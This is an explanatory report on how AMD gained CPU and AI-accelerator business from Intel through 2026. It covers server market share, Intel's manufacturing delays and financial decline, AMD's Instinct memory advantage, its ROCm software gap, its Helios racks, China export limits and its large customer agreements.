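In the latest quarter, AMD set records in servers and laptops but lost about five percentage points of the desktop market, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel reclaims overall CPU market share for the first time since 2025*. HardverFokusz.hu's *Intel 5,1 százalékpontot nyert az asztali processzorok piacán* (2026) reports that, according to Mercury, Intel had probably been sending too few chips to the desktop market and redirected supply there when laptop demand fell. AMD was short of chips, and it relies more on gaming PCs, whose sales suffered from a shortage of graphics cards. Intel's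 share of all x86 processors, including those in consoles and other equipment, rose from 65.9% to 66.1%, according to Lilly (2026), in *AMD Snatches More Server CPU Share As Intel Rallies In Desktop Market*.

Intel shipped more server processors in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, even though its share fell. Total server CPU shipments rose by nearly 20% over that period, and AMD's share rose by 7.3 points to 34.5%. AMD's shipments must therefore have grown by about half and Intel's by about 8%. AMD supplied roughly 70% of the extra processors, so it was mostly winning new business rather than displacing Intel's existing sales.

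### Why AMD's share of revenue is higher

AMD's share of the server CPU market is larger by revenue than by units. The company took 36.4% of revenue in the last quarter of 2024 and 41.3% a year later, according to HotHardware's *AMD Surges To 36% Desktop CPU Share*. In the first quarter of 2026, it took 46.2% of revenue with 33.2% of units, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD reaches 46% of server x86 CPU revenue*.

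These figures imply that AMD's average server CPU sold for about 73% more than Intel's, partly because AMD sells many processors with high core counts, which cost more. AMD's share of revenue was 1.39 times its share of units (46.2% versus 33.2%), while Intel's was 0.81 times (53.8% versus 66.8%).

Intel also includes cheaper CPUs for networking and storage equipment in its data center business, while AMD counts similar chips elsewhere. According to *Intel’s CPU Market Share Falls To 31-Year Low* (Martin, 2026), AMD's unit share for the second quarter of 2026 would be 46.4% instead of 34.5% if Mercury compared only EPYC with Xeon SP, Intel's main server line. If both calculations use the same number of EPYC chips, about two fifths of the server CPUs that Mercury counts for Intel are not Xeon SP.

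This makes the 73% a poor measure of the price difference between comparable chips. On the narrower count, AMD had about 43.5% of unit sales in the first quarter, close to its 46.2% share of revenue. If Intel's networking and storage chips had brought in almost no revenue, the average EPYC would have cost only about 12% more than the average Xeon SP. They did bring in some, so the real difference is larger than 12%, but it is below 73% as long as those chips are cheaper than the main Xeons.

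AMD also earns more per desktop chip than Intel. At the end of 2025, it had 36.4% of desktop unit sales and 42.6% of revenue, which implies an average price about 30% above Intel's. But in laptops, AMD's average price was slightly lower than Intel's, according to heise online's *Processors*.

### Why large buyers took years to switch

AMD's Rome server chips cost much less per core than Intel's Xeons in 2019, but AMD's share of server units was only 7.1% at the end of 2020. Buyers had reasons to wait, even though they didn't have to rewrite their software to switch.

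Server buyers were slow to switch to EPYC partly because of AMD's record. Its Opteron processors had won about a quarter of the server market by 2006, but AMD then fell behind and almost disappeared from it. A company that chooses a server processor expects to buy compatible successors for years, and one good generation couldn't show that AMD would supply them. Naples was also a risky first purchase because of its uneven memory delays. By the time Milan arrived in 2021, buyers had seen three competitive generations. AMD still presents reliability as a selling point, and advertised "five generations of on-time roadmap execution" at Turin's launch.

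Switching to EPYC also took time. The chips don't fit Intel's motherboards, so server makers had to design new ones, and buyers had to test the complete machines with their own software. A large cloud company may spend many months testing before it orders in volume, because a fault that is rare on one server will occur regularly across hundreds of thousands. AMD also needed software companies to tune and certify their products for its chips. In 2017 it warned investors that losing these companies' support could seriously damage its sales.

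Mixing Intel and AMD servers can also be inconvenient. Most data centers divide each server into virtual machines, which behave like separate computers. Operators often move a running virtual machine to another server, for instance before maintenance. This generally doesn't work between Intel and AMD servers, because their processors support slightly different instructions, and a running program may already depend on one that the new server lacks. So a company with a few hundred Intel servers had a reason to keep buying them. Cloud companies could switch more easily, since they could build large separate groups of AMD servers and let customers choose.

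Limited supply also held AMD back, because it shared TSMC's factories with Apple and other large customers. During the 2021 chip shortage, AMD couldn't meet demand. Intel had its own factories and could promise large volumes, even of less competitive processors.

Once cloud companies had done this work for one generation, they could adopt the next more easily. In November 2026, Lisa Su said that the largest cloud providers offered more than 540 types of virtual server running on Turin (Kovar, 2026, *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*). She also said that sales of server CPUs to cloud companies and to other businesses had each more than doubled in a year, partly because of demand from AI agents.

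### What the new products did to revenue

AMD's annual revenue grew more than fivefold between 2016 and 2022. The figures below are in billions of dollars, as each company reported them at the time.

| Year | AMD | Intel | Intel's revenue as a multiple of AMD's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 4.27 | 59.4 | 13.9 |
| 2017 | 5.33 | 62.8 | 11.8 |
| 2018 | 6.48 | 70.8 | 10.9 |
| 2019 | 6.73 | 72.0 | 10.7 |
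| 2020 | 9.76 | 77.9 | 8.0 |
| 2021 | 16.43 | 79.0 | 4.8 |
| 2022 | 23.60 | 63.1 | 2.7 |

AMD's revenue rose only 4% in 2019 because falling sales of chips for the aging PlayStation 4 and Xbox One offset much of the growth in Ryzen and EPYC. Most of AMD's revenue growth came after 2020.

Much of that later growth was not business taken from Intel. AMD's revenue rose by $13.8 billion between 2020 and 2022. Its Data Center segment contributed $4.4 billion and its PC processors $1.0 billion, so at most about 40% of the increase came from markets where AMD competed directly with Intel's main products. Another $4.1 billion came from Gaming, helped by new PlayStation and Xbox consoles. These consoles used Zen 2 cores, but AMD had also supplied the previous generation. The remaining $4.4 billion came from Embedded, almost entirely because AMD bought the chip company Xilinx in February 2022.

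Intel's revenue kept growing until 2021, even as AMD's server share passed 10%, because the market was expanding fast enough for both. In 2022 Intel's revenue fell by about $16 billion, while AMD's combined revenue from data centers and PC processors rose by only $1.7 billion. Sales that moved directly to AMD can therefore explain only a small part of the fall, though competition from AMD may have cost Intel more by forcing it to lower prices.

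## Why did Intel's revenue fall after 2021?

Intel's revenue peaked at $79.0 billion in 2021, an average of $19.8 billion a quarter, then fell by a third over the next four years. At its 2021 rate, Intel would still be well ahead of AMD's forecast of about $17 billion for the fourth quarter of 2026.

| Year | Revenue ($ billion) | Gross margin (%) | Net profit or loss ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
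| 2015 | 55.4 | 62.6 | 11.4 |
| 2016 | 59.4 | 61.0 | 10.3 |
| 2017 | 62.8 | 62.3 | 9.6 |
| 2018 | 70.8 | 61.7 | 21.1 |
| 2019 | 72.0 | 58.6 | 21.0 |
| 2020 | 77.9 | 56.0 | 20.9 |
| 2021 | 79.0 | 55.4 | 19.9 |
| 2022 | 63.1 | 42.6 | 8.0 |
| 2023 | 54.2 | 40.0 | 1.7 |
| 2024 | 53.1 | 32.7 | −18.8 |
| 2025 | 52.9 | 34.8 | −0.3 |

The figures come from Intel's annual reports and results, except those for 2020, which come from Finboard's *INTEL CORP【INTC】*, a page of financial data.

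Intel's annual revenue fell by $26.2 billion between 2021 and 2025, and $24.8 billion of that drop came in the first two years. The next table shows how much each business's revenue changed over those two years, in billions of dollars, based on Intel's annual report for 2023.

| Business | 2022 | 2023 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop chips | −6.7 | −1.8 | −8.5 |
| Desktop chips | −1.8 | −0.5 | −2.3 |
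| Other products of the PC group | −0.9 | −0.2 | −1.1 |
| Data center | −3.3 | −3.9 | −7.2 |
| Networking and edge computing | +0.7 | −2.6 | −1.9 |
| Flash memory, sold to SK hynix | −4.3 | – | −4.3 |
| Everything else | +0.3 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| Total | −16.0 | −8.8 | −24.8 |

Intel lost its flash memory revenue because it sold the business at the end of 2021, not because customers moved to a rival. Even without flash memory, Intel's revenue averaged $18.7 billion a quarter in 2021, more than AMD now forecasts. Intel later sold most of Altera too, but that had little effect on annual revenue before 2026.

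### The end of the pandemic PC boom

PCs account for almost half of the two-year fall. During the pandemic, people bought computers to work and study at home, and in 2022 many did not need another. Intel shipped 36% fewer laptop chips that year. The average price of those chips rose 15%, mainly because schools, which buy cheap models, made up a smaller share of sales. Futurum Group's *Intel Q4 2022 and FY 2022 Results* also ties the decline to the end of pandemic spending.

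AMD can't have caused the fall in Intel's laptop revenue. AMD's share of x86 laptop processors dropped from 21.6% to 16.4% during 2022, so Intel was gaining share of a shrinking market.

PC makers had also built up stocks of processors, which they used up during the first half of 2023. Intel had added to these stocks by offering customers incentives to buy early. The incentives, mostly for PC chips, added about $1.7 billion to Intel's revenue in the last quarter of 2022, some of which would probably otherwise have come in 2023.

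The pandemic explains the timing of the fall better than its size. Intel's revenue was $72.0 billion in 2019, before the boom, so a return to that level would have been a fall of about $7 billion. Revenue was likely to drop below that level for a year or two because so many people had new computers. But in 2025 it was still $19 billion lower than in 2019.

Part of the fall came from Apple, which began replacing Intel's processors in its Mac computers in November 2020 and finished in 2023. Intel doesn't report what it earned from Apple, but Apple was selling around 20 million Macs a year, so if Intel received $150 for each processor, the switch cost it roughly $3 billion a year in revenue. Intel had already lost some of this by 2021, and the rest is included in the laptop and desktop figures above. Apple had also stopped putting Intel modems, which connect phones to mobile networks, in new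 iPhones. Intel gave the winding down of its modem business as one reason for the $0.9 billion fall in the PC group's other revenue.

### How much server business went to AMD?

Intel's data center revenue fell by $7.2 billion in two years, while AMD's EPYC processors gained share. Comparing Intel's shipments with the whole market's indicates roughly how much of the fall was due to AMD.

In 2022 Intel shipped 16% fewer server processors than in 2021. Pat Gelsinger, its chief executive at the time, told analysts that shipments across the industry had fallen by a mid-single-digit percentage, according to a MarketBeat transcript (2023). If Intel had kept its share, its shipments would have fallen by about 5%, so lost share accounts for roughly two thirds of the decline. The estimate is about half using Mercury Research's counts, in which Intel's share of x86 server processors fell from about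 89% to 82% during the year. That loss by itself would have reduced Intel's shipments by about 8%.

Intel shipped 37% fewer server processors in 2023, mostly because the market shrank. Its share of the market fell only to about 77%, which alone would have reduced its shipments by 7%.

Applying these proportions to revenue suggests that AMD's gains cost Intel $2 billion to $3 billion over the two years, about a tenth of the total fall in its revenue. The loss may have been larger, because the estimate excludes any price cuts Intel made to keep customers.

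Intel's server shipments fell another 10% in 2024. By then it was shipping less than half as many server processors as in 2021, though the newer ones had more cores and sold for more. Because servers stay in use for years, Intel's presence in data centers shrank less than its sales. In its annual report for 2024, Intel put its share of the world's main data center workloads at nearly three quarters.

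Cloud companies may also have bought fewer CPUs because they were spending more on AI accelerators, mostly from Nvidia, after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Intel gives no figure for this. When its data center sales fell again at the end of 2023, Intel blamed a smaller server CPU market, competition from AMD and customers' leftover stock, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel posts mixed financial report, demonstrates growth but 2023 revenues are down* (2024).

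After subtracting AMD's gains, about $3 billion of the fall in Intel's data center revenue in 2023 remains. Leftover stock explains some of that, and the shift to accelerators can explain at most the rest. Hyperscalers, the companies with the largest cloud data centers, made up a smaller part of Intel's server sales in 2023. This could be because they were moving money to accelerators or because they were buying from AMD, since they were among its best customers.

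### What went wrong at 10 nm

Intel's server chips were vulnerable to AMD largely because its factories had fallen behind. Intel had planned to start selling chips made on its 10 nm process in 2016. It shipped a few in 2018 and began volume shipments in 2019, but didn't release 10 nm chips for mainstream servers until 2021.

Names such as "10 nm" are labels for a generation and don't measure any one part of a chip. Intel wanted its 10 nm process to fit 2.7 times as many transistors into the same area as its 14 nm process, compared with the usual doubling between generations. That required placing the finest wires 36 nm apart, measured center to center.

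Chip factories print patterns by shining light through a mask onto a light-sensitive coating. The machines at the time used light with a wavelength of 193 nm, and a single exposure could print lines no closer than about 80 nm. To get around this limit, chipmakers printed a set of lines, coated the sides of each with a thin film and then removed the original lines. This left two strips of film for every line, which halved the spacing to about 40 nm. Repeating the procedure could halve it again, to about 20 nm.

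Intel's 36 nm wire spacing was slightly too small for one round, so the company needed two. TSMC used 40 nm spacing in its 7 nm process and needed only one. The two processes packed transistors about equally densely, even though Intel called its process 10 nm.

Each extra round adds steps, and a mistake in any of them can ruin a chip. In April 2018 Brian Krzanich, then Intel's chief executive, told analysts that some features needed five or six patterning steps. Intel was also using cobalt instead of copper for the finest wires, and saving space by putting electrical contacts directly on top of the transistors' gates, the parts that switch them on and off. Introducing these new techniques together made it harder to find out what was causing the defects.

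Newer machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nm, can print such fine lines directly, but they weren't ready for volume production when Intel designed the process. Intel first used EUV in a product at the end of 2023, with a later process called Intel 4.

The yield formula for AMD's chiplets, exp(−A × D), where A is chip area and D is defect density, also helps explain why Intel's server chips were delayed the longest. At a hypothetical 0.5 defects per square centimeter, 61% of 100-square-millimeter laptop chips would work, but only 5% of 600-square-millimeter server chips would. Intel could therefore sell laptop chips made on a process that still produced far too many defects for large Xeons.

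Until then Intel kept adding cores to its 14 nm chips. This made the chips larger, so each wafer yielded fewer of them, and Intel ran short of factory capacity. In 2019 it prioritized chips for servers and expensive PCs and lost share in cheaper PCs. Intel acknowledged in its annual report for that year that outside foundries had developed competitive processes during the delay, and that companies using them had benefited.

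The delay did little visible damage to Intel's revenue while the server market was still growing. It hurt sales more once customers had enough processors and could be choosier.

It also made Intel's chips more expensive to produce. In 2021, Intel renamed an improved version of its 10 nm process Intel 7. As this version and an earlier one replaced the 14 nm process, higher costs per chip reduced gross profit by $2.7 billion in 2022. Intel 7 reduced it by another $1.7 billion in 2023. That year, Intel's newest Xeons still used Intel 7, while AMD's newest EPYC processors used TSMC's 5 nm process.

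### Why Intel couldn't simply switch to TSMC

AMD left GlobalFoundries for TSMC when its old supplier stopped developing new processes. For Intel the same move would have been much harder.

A processor's layout depends on the manufacturing process used to make it. Each process has its own rules for wire spacing, its own library of small prebuilt circuits, and its own transistor speeds. Moving a design to another process means laying out billions of transistors again, then checking timing and power use. Intel had spent decades developing its designs and processes together, which had helped when its factories led the industry.

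Even moving a design between two of Intel's own processes was difficult. In 2021 Intel released its Rocket Lake desktop chips, with a core it had designed for 10 nm and then adapted to 14 nm. The core took up so much more space that the top model had eight cores, down from ten in the chip it replaced.

Intel would also have needed a very large amount of TSMC's capacity, which Apple, AMD and others were already using.

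Intel's own factories also made outsourcing more expensive. Suppose a chip costs Intel $100 to make, of which $70 pays for buildings and machines it has already bought and $30 pays for materials and other costs that vary with output. If an outside foundry makes the chip for $90 and Intel's factory stands idle, Intel avoids only the $30. It still bears the $70, so the chip costs it $160. At the end of 2019, Intel owned $55.4 billion of property and equipment.

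Gelsinger, who became chief executive in February 2021, decided to invest more in manufacturing instead. He planned to develop new processes quickly and to make chips for other companies, which would spread the cost of the factories over more wafers. Intel also started buying more from TSMC, especially after it began dividing its PC processors into chiplets, because TSMC could then make some of the pieces.

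By the end of 2023 Intel had $43.4 billion invested in factories and equipment that weren't yet in use. The cost of older equipment was also reducing its profits, but in January 2023 Intel lessened the effect by assuming that some of its machines would last eight years instead of five. This spread their cost over a longer period and improved its operating result for the year by about $2.9 billion. Intel reported an operating profit of just $93 million for 2023, so without the change it would have reported a loss.

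### Intel's missed chance in AI accelerators

Intel's lost CPU sales can be roughly measured. Intel also missed most of the new market for AI accelerators, although it had been trying to build them since long before ChatGPT.

Intel's manufacturing problems affected some of the early attempts. Intel planned to supply a 10 nm accelerator called Knights Hill for Aurora, a supercomputer due at Argonne National Laboratory in 2018, but canceled the chip in 2017. The replacement, a GPU later named Data Center GPU Max, was going to use Intel's next process, but in July 2020 Intel said this process was running about a year late too. Intel had TSMC make the GPU's main computing pieces instead and finished installing the chips in Aurora in 2023. That year it also canceled the GPU's planned successor, Rialto Bridge.

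Intel also bought companies that designed AI chips. It acquired Nervana in 2016 and Habana Labs, an Israeli company, for about $2 billion in December 2019. It soon dropped Nervana's chips in favor of Habana's Gaudi accelerators.

Intel aimed for about $500 million of Gaudi revenue in 2024, the year Gaudi 3 went on sale. In October, Gelsinger said Intel would miss the target. He blamed the change from Gaudi 2 to Gaudi 3 and software that was too hard to use. Intel recorded $922 million of charges related to Gaudi inventory that year, nearly twice its Gaudi revenue target.

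Customers also had reason to hesitate because Gaudi was not a general-purpose GPU and Intel planned to replace it with one, Falcon Shores. A company that adapted its software to Gaudi might soon have had to adapt it again. After hearing from customers, Intel decided to keep Falcon Shores as an internal test chip and moved on to another GPU, Jaguar Shores.

In January 2025 Michelle Johnston Holthaus, then head of Intel's products business, said she was unhappy with Intel's position and conceded that the company did not yet have a meaningful part in the market for AI chips in cloud data centers (Intel, 2025). Its main role there was supplying the CPUs that work alongside other companies' accelerators.

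### The losses of 2024

Intel lost $18.8 billion in 2024, including $16.6 billion in the third quarter. Most of the loss came from accounting charges that didn't use cash that year.

The largest charge, $9.9 billion, was for tax. Companies can record future tax savings as an asset if they expect to earn enough profit to use them. Intel was no longer confident that it would earn enough in the United States, so it wrote down most of that asset. It also recorded charges of $3.3 billion on manufacturing equipment, mostly for Intel 7, and $3.1 billion on past acquisitions. Restructuring cost another $2.8 billion. Together, these items slightly exceed the net loss.

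The underlying business was still in trouble. Intel's product groups made an operating profit of $13.2 billion in 2024, but its foundry business, which runs its factories, had an operating loss of $13.4 billion. The foundry's revenue from outside customers was only $385 million. Intel hoped the foundry would break even by the end of 2027, Manufacturing Dive reported.

Intel was also short of the cash it needed for its investments. Its operations brought in $8.3 billion, while it spent $23.9 billion on property and equipment. It had $22.1 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of the year, so it was not as short of cash as AMD had been in 2015, but it couldn't keep spending at that rate without outside money. In August it had announced that it would cut about 15% of its workforce and stop paying a dividend.

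Gelsinger left on 1 December 2024. Holthaus and Zinsner, the chief financial officer, ran the company together until March 2025, when Lip-Bu Tan took over. Tan had led Cadence, which makes software for designing chips, and had sat on Intel's board until August 2024.

### A new chief executive and new investors

Tan cut costs further. Intel had 108,900 employees at the end of 2024 and 85,100 a year later, although about 3,000 of those who left went with Altera. Spending on property and equipment fell 39% to $14.6 billion. In January 2026 Tan told analysts that he had simplified the organization and hired new leaders from outside, according to AllMind's *Q4 2025 Intel Corp Earnings Call*.

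Three investors agreed to put $15.9 billion into Intel in 2025:

| Investor | Amount ($ billion) | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| US government | 8.9 | $5.7 billion paid in the third quarter; the rest depends on work for the government |
| Nvidia | 5.0 | Agreed in September and completed in the fourth quarter |
| SoftBank | 2.0 | Bought shares in the third quarter |

The government had already promised its part as grants, mainly under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes chip factories in the United States. Under the agreement of August 2025, Intel received much of the money sooner but had to give the government a stake of about 10%. The remaining $3.2 billion is for Secure Enclave, a program to make chips for the military.

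When Nvidia invested in Intel, the two companies agreed to develop processors together for PCs and data centers. Intel also received $5.2 billion from selling a majority stake in Altera and some of its shares in Mobileye (Intel, 2025).

None of this money counts as revenue, but it raised Intel's cash and short-term investments from $22.1 billion at the end of 2024 to $37.4 billion at the end of 2025. The number of Intel shares rose by 15% during 2025, largely through these deals, so each existing share now represents a smaller part of the company.

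Intel's sales had stopped falling but weren't yet growing. Its net loss for 2025 was only $0.3 billion, but that included a $5.3 billion gain from businesses it had sold.

### Growth in 2026

Intel (2026) reported revenue of $13.6 billion for the first quarter of 2026, up 7% from a year earlier and $0.9 billion above the top of its forecast. In the second quarter, revenue rose 25% to $16.1 billion, $1.3 billion above the top of the forecast. Tan called this Intel's strongest revenue growth in more than fifteen years.

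Most of the increase came from data centers. Revenue in that segment rose 22% in the first quarter and 59% in the second, when it accounted for about 70% of Intel's growth. In January, Zinsner said cloud companies' demand for server CPUs over the previous two quarters had caught Intel off guard, according to CRN Asia's *Intel expects CPU shortage to peak before April*. In the second quarter, Intel's factories also produced more working chips per wafer and finished them faster, so the company had more to sell.

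Intel still reported net losses in both quarters. The first-quarter loss of $3.7 billion came from restructuring charges and a write-down of Mobileye's recorded value, according to Tom's Hardware (2026), and the second-quarter loss came from the shares set aside for the government. However, Intel made an operating profit of $1.8 billion in the second quarter, compared with an operating loss of $3.2 billion a year earlier.

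If Intel's fourth-quarter revenue matches the midpoint of its forecast, its 2026 revenue will be about $61.7 billion. That would be 17% more than in 2025, the first annual increase since 2021, but still 22% below the 2021 peak.

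## How did AMD build a business in AI accelerators?

AMD sold more than $5 billion of its Instinct accelerators in 2024, the year Intel missed its $500 million target for Gaudi. AMD had started at about the same time as Intel, announcing its first Instinct cards in December 2016, a few months after Intel agreed to buy Nervana. Instinct was also a small business for most of the next seven years.

### From gaming cards to the MI300X

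The first Instinct cards used the same GPU designs as AMD's gaming cards. In 2020 AMD introduced a separate design for data centers, CDNA, which replaces the circuits that draw images with more circuits for arithmetic.

Instinct's early successes were in supercomputers. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, has more than 37,000 Instinct MI250X GPUs and in 2022 became the first machine on the Top500 ranking to exceed a billion billion calculations per second. National laboratories were good customers for a newcomer because they plan years ahead and adapt much of their own software. But they place few orders, and Frontier did little to win AMD business from AI companies. Scientific simulations usually need 64-bit numbers, while AI models work with 16 bits or fewer.

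AMD launched the MI300X in December 2023, a year after ChatGPT came out. That October, it had forecast $2 billion of data center GPU sales for 2024, and by the following October it had raised the forecast four times, to $5 billion. MI300 sales exceeded $1 billion in the second quarter of 2024. Zafar reports in *AMD Grows Data Center Revenue By 115% As AI Products Take Hold* that these sales helped raise AMD's data center revenue by 115% that quarter and the segment's operating profit by 405%. Accelerators made up about 40% of the segment's $12.6 billion of revenue in 2024.

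The MI350 series followed in June 2025. By November AMD (2025) was calling it the fastest-ramping product in the company's history.

### Why memory was the selling point

To run an AI model, accelerators must hold its parameters (the numbers set during training) in their own memory. In 2023 each parameter usually took two bytes, so a 70-billion-parameter model such as Meta's Llama 2 70B needed 140 GB. Nvidia's main accelerator, the H100, had 80 GB, so the model needed two of them. A single AMD MI300X, with 192 GB, could hold the whole model.

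The memory left after loading the parameters limits how many conversations the GPUs can handle at once. For each conversation, the GPU stores intermediate results for the text so far to avoid recomputing them for every new word. In Llama 2 70B, these take about 0.33 MB per token (a word or part of a word), or 1.3 GB for a conversation of 4,096 tokens. One MI300X has 52 GB left, enough for about 38 such conversations, while two H100s have 20 GB left between them, enough for about 15. In practice, other data takes up some of this space, but the MI300X still has room for more conversations.

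Serving more conversations at once lowers the cost of each. To produce a token, the GPU has to read the model's parameters from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. A GPU serving 38 conversations together can use each read for all of them.

The MI300X's memory advantage was clearest with the largest models. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, takes 810 GB of memory at two bytes per parameter. A server with eight H100s has 640 GB, so operators had to compress the model or spread it over two servers. A server with eight MI300Xs has 1,536 GB. Meta ran all its live traffic for the model on the MI300X that year.

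AMD fitted so much memory into the MI300X partly by using chiplets again. The package combines eight computing chiplets with eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits next to the processor and delivers data much faster than ordinary memory.

Nvidia has since narrowed the gap:

| AMD accelerator | Launch | Memory (GB) | Nvidia rival | Memory (GB) | AMD's memory as a multiple of Nvidia's |
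|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI300X | December 2023 | 192 | H100 | 80 | 2.4 |
| MI325X | October 2024 | 256 | H200 | 141 | 1.8 |
| MI355X | June 2025 | 288 | B200 | 192 | 1.5 |
| MI455X | July 2026 | 432 | Rubin | 288 | 1.5 |

Extra memory is worth little to a customer whose model already fits without it. According to GamesBeat, Su told analysts in August 2026 that the benefit depends on the workload. The extra memory is also expensive to provide. Eastmoney's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026), a Chinese account of AMD's November call with analysts, lists the rising price of HBM among the pressures on AMD's profit.

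### Why ROCm held AMD back

Unlike EPYC and Xeon, AMD's and Nvidia's GPUs have no common instruction set, so software for one doesn't run directly on the other.

Nvidia released CUDA, its toolkit for programming GPUs, in 2007, and AMD released its equivalent, ROCm, in 2016. By then university courses taught CUDA, and Nvidia had built up libraries of kernels, the small programs that carry out one operation on a GPU, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. To run fast, a kernel has to suit the chip, including how much data each part can hold and how quickly it can fetch more. AMD provides a tool that translates CUDA code, but a translated kernel may run slowly until someone tunes it for AMD's hardware.

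Most AI developers use PyTorch, which calls CUDA or ROCm, instead of writing their own kernels. Common models therefore ran on Instinct with few changes. But newer techniques often arrived first as CUDA kernels, so AMD's customers had to wait for a ROCm version or write one.

The research firm SemiAnalysis measured the effect of this in December 2024. When multiplying tables of 16-bit numbers, the MI300X reached about 620 trillion operations per second, 47% of its theoretical maximum of 1,307 trillion. Nvidia's H100 reached about 720 trillion, or 73% of its maximum. AMD's chip was therefore 14% slower in the test, although its theoretical maximum was about a third higher. SemiAnalysis also found bugs in AMD's public software that made it difficult to train models without help from AMD's engineers. The tests covered training, where AMD was weakest, and AMD has released several major versions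 of ROCm since.

The software problem is easier for large customers to overcome. Suppose a company spends $50 million on engineers to adapt its models to AMD's accelerators. If the accelerators are 10% cheaper, the company saves $1 billion on what would have been a $10 billion order. With the same discount, a company buying 100 accelerators that would have been $35,000 each saves only $350,000, which might not pay for one engineer. This helps explain why a handful of AI developers and cloud companies account for AMD's largest agreements.

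Their work can also improve ROCm for others. ABI Research expects other customers to benefit from most of the improvements AMD makes to ROCm's libraries and kernels for Meta. OpenAI develops Triton, a language for writing kernels that can run on both AMD and Nvidia GPUs, and AMD's *AAI 2026* describes joint work using Triton to tune OpenAI's models for Instinct.

AI models are now doing some of the tuning. AMD and Anthropic are using Claude, Anthropic's model, to develop ROCm faster. According to Eastmoney, AMD told analysts in November that one engineer at Anthropic had used Claude to get the company's latest model running well on a rack of MI355X accelerators in a weekend. ROCm 10, released in 2026, includes a tool that finds bottlenecks in a customer's software and tests fixes for them. If such tools work as well on ordinary customers' code, CUDA's head start will matter less. However,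 the Anthropic example comes from AMD and involves an unusually skilled customer.

AMD reported in November 2025 that downloads of ROCm had risen tenfold in a year. Downloads are a weak measure of use, since automated systems may download the same software repeatedly. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the analyst Jacob Bourne still called Nvidia's CUDA advantage "formidable" in August 2026, although he thought AMD was becoming a competitor in complete AI systems.

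### What a rack-scale system adds

The largest AI models need many accelerators, which must constantly exchange results. AMD's MI300X and MI350 servers each connect eight GPUs with fast direct links. Data going to GPUs in other servers travels over the data center's network, which is much slower.

This matters especially for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many specialized parts ("experts") and send each token to only a few of them. The experts are on different GPUs, so tokens move between GPUs at many points in the calculation. If some of those transfers use the slower network, expensive accelerators are idle for part of the time.

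Nvidia developed a rack that directly links 72 GPUs, and customers began installing it in volume in 2025. AMD had nothing comparable until Helios, which also links 72 GPUs. Together, the GPUs in Helios have about 31 TB of memory, compared with 2.3 TB in a server with eight MI355Xs. Helios uses the MI455X, the model for large AI systems in a series that AMD calls both MI400 and MI450.

AMD also makes most of the other important chips in the rack. In its launch slides, AMD (2026) lists a Venice EPYC processor, a network card called Vulcano and a Salina data processing unit, which takes over networking and storage work from the CPU. AMD can therefore earn more for each accelerator it sells, and customers have less to assemble and test.

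Designing a rack required skills AMD had lacked since it closed its server-system business, SeaMicro, in 2015. In March 2025 AMD bought ZT Systems, which built servers for cloud providers, mainly to acquire its engineers. Later that year it sold ZT's factories to Sanmina, which kept AMD from competing with the companies that build its systems. HPE, Dell, Lenovo and Supermicro were due to begin shipping AMD's Helios rack in the fourth quarter of 2026.

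AMD said in November 2025 that Helios would arrive in the third quarter of 2026, and Kovar reports that it met that date. Production was still at an early stage in early November 2026, and AMD expected a large increase in the fourth quarter. It plans to launch the next series, the MI500, in 2027.

### The export limits on the MI308

Much of AMD's accelerator growth stalled in mid-2025 because of US limits on exports of AI chips to China. AMD had designed the MI308, a less powerful version of the MI300, to comply with those limits, but in April 2025 the US government required a license to export that chip as well.

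AMD already had MI308 stock and orders with suppliers that it couldn't easily redirect. In the second quarter it recorded $800 million of charges for them. The charges reduced its non-GAAP gross margin from about 54% to 43%, and AMD made a GAAP operating loss of $134 million. It also lost sales, which it had estimated at about $700 million for that quarter and $1.5 billion for the year. Data center revenue fell from $3.7 billion in the first quarter to $3.2 billion in the second.

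The government later allowed some sales, but AMD sold no MI308s to China in the third quarter of 2025 (AMD, 2025). In the fourth quarter, it sold about $390 million worth and reversed $360 million of the earlier charges (AMD, 2026), leaving a net charge of about $440 million for the year. The reversal made the quarter look unusually profitable because AMD had already counted the cost of those chips as a loss. Without the reversal and the China sales, the non-GAAP gross margin would have been about 55% instead of 57%.

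AMD expected another $100 million of MI308 sales to China in the first quarter of 2026, about 1% of its revenue. Its forecast for the third quarter no longer mentioned these sales. At $100 million a quarter, they would make up less than 1% of the $17 billion that AMD forecasts for the fourth quarter, too little to affect the comparison with Intel.

The restrictions made AMD's growth in 2026 look larger by reducing its sales in 2025. Data center revenue rose 107% in the second quarter from a year earlier, but the increase would have been about 70% if AMD had made the $700 million of sales it said it lost in 2025.

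### Who has agreed to buy

AMD's largest agreements specify electrical power instead of a number of chips. Power often limits a data center, and a multi-year agreement can cover several generations of accelerators that use different amounts of power. One gigawatt (GW) is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

| Customer | Announced | Size | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | October 2025 | 6 GW | First 1 GW begins in the second half of 2026 |
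| Oracle | October 2025 | 50,000 GPUs at first | Begins in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Meta | February 2026 | 6 GW | Five years, with the first 1 GW beginning in the second half of 2026 |
| Anthropic | July 2026 | Up to 2 GW | First racks running by November 2026 |
| Microsoft | Mid-2026 | No size published | First racks running by November 2026 |

Oracle's first order, for 50,000 GPUs, is small next to the others. It would need about 0.09 GW of power, based on The Next Platform's ratio of about 550,000 GPUs per gigawatt. Wccftech reports that Oracle plans to add more through 2027 and beyond. Meta's first gigawatt will use a custom version of the MI450. AMD described the Microsoft deployment only as "at scale".

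The planned OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic deployments total up to 14 GW, but AMD can't count any of this as revenue until it delivers the equipment. Anthropic's 2 GW is an upper limit, and most of the OpenAI and Meta deployments are years away. AMD has also given OpenAI and Meta warrants to buy its shares, which depend partly on how much equipment they take, and it has invested $1 billion in Meta and committed $5 billion to Anthropic, according to Wheatley (2026), in *AMD beats expectations as agentic AI sparks its data center revenue growth*.

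### What is a gigawatt worth to AMD?

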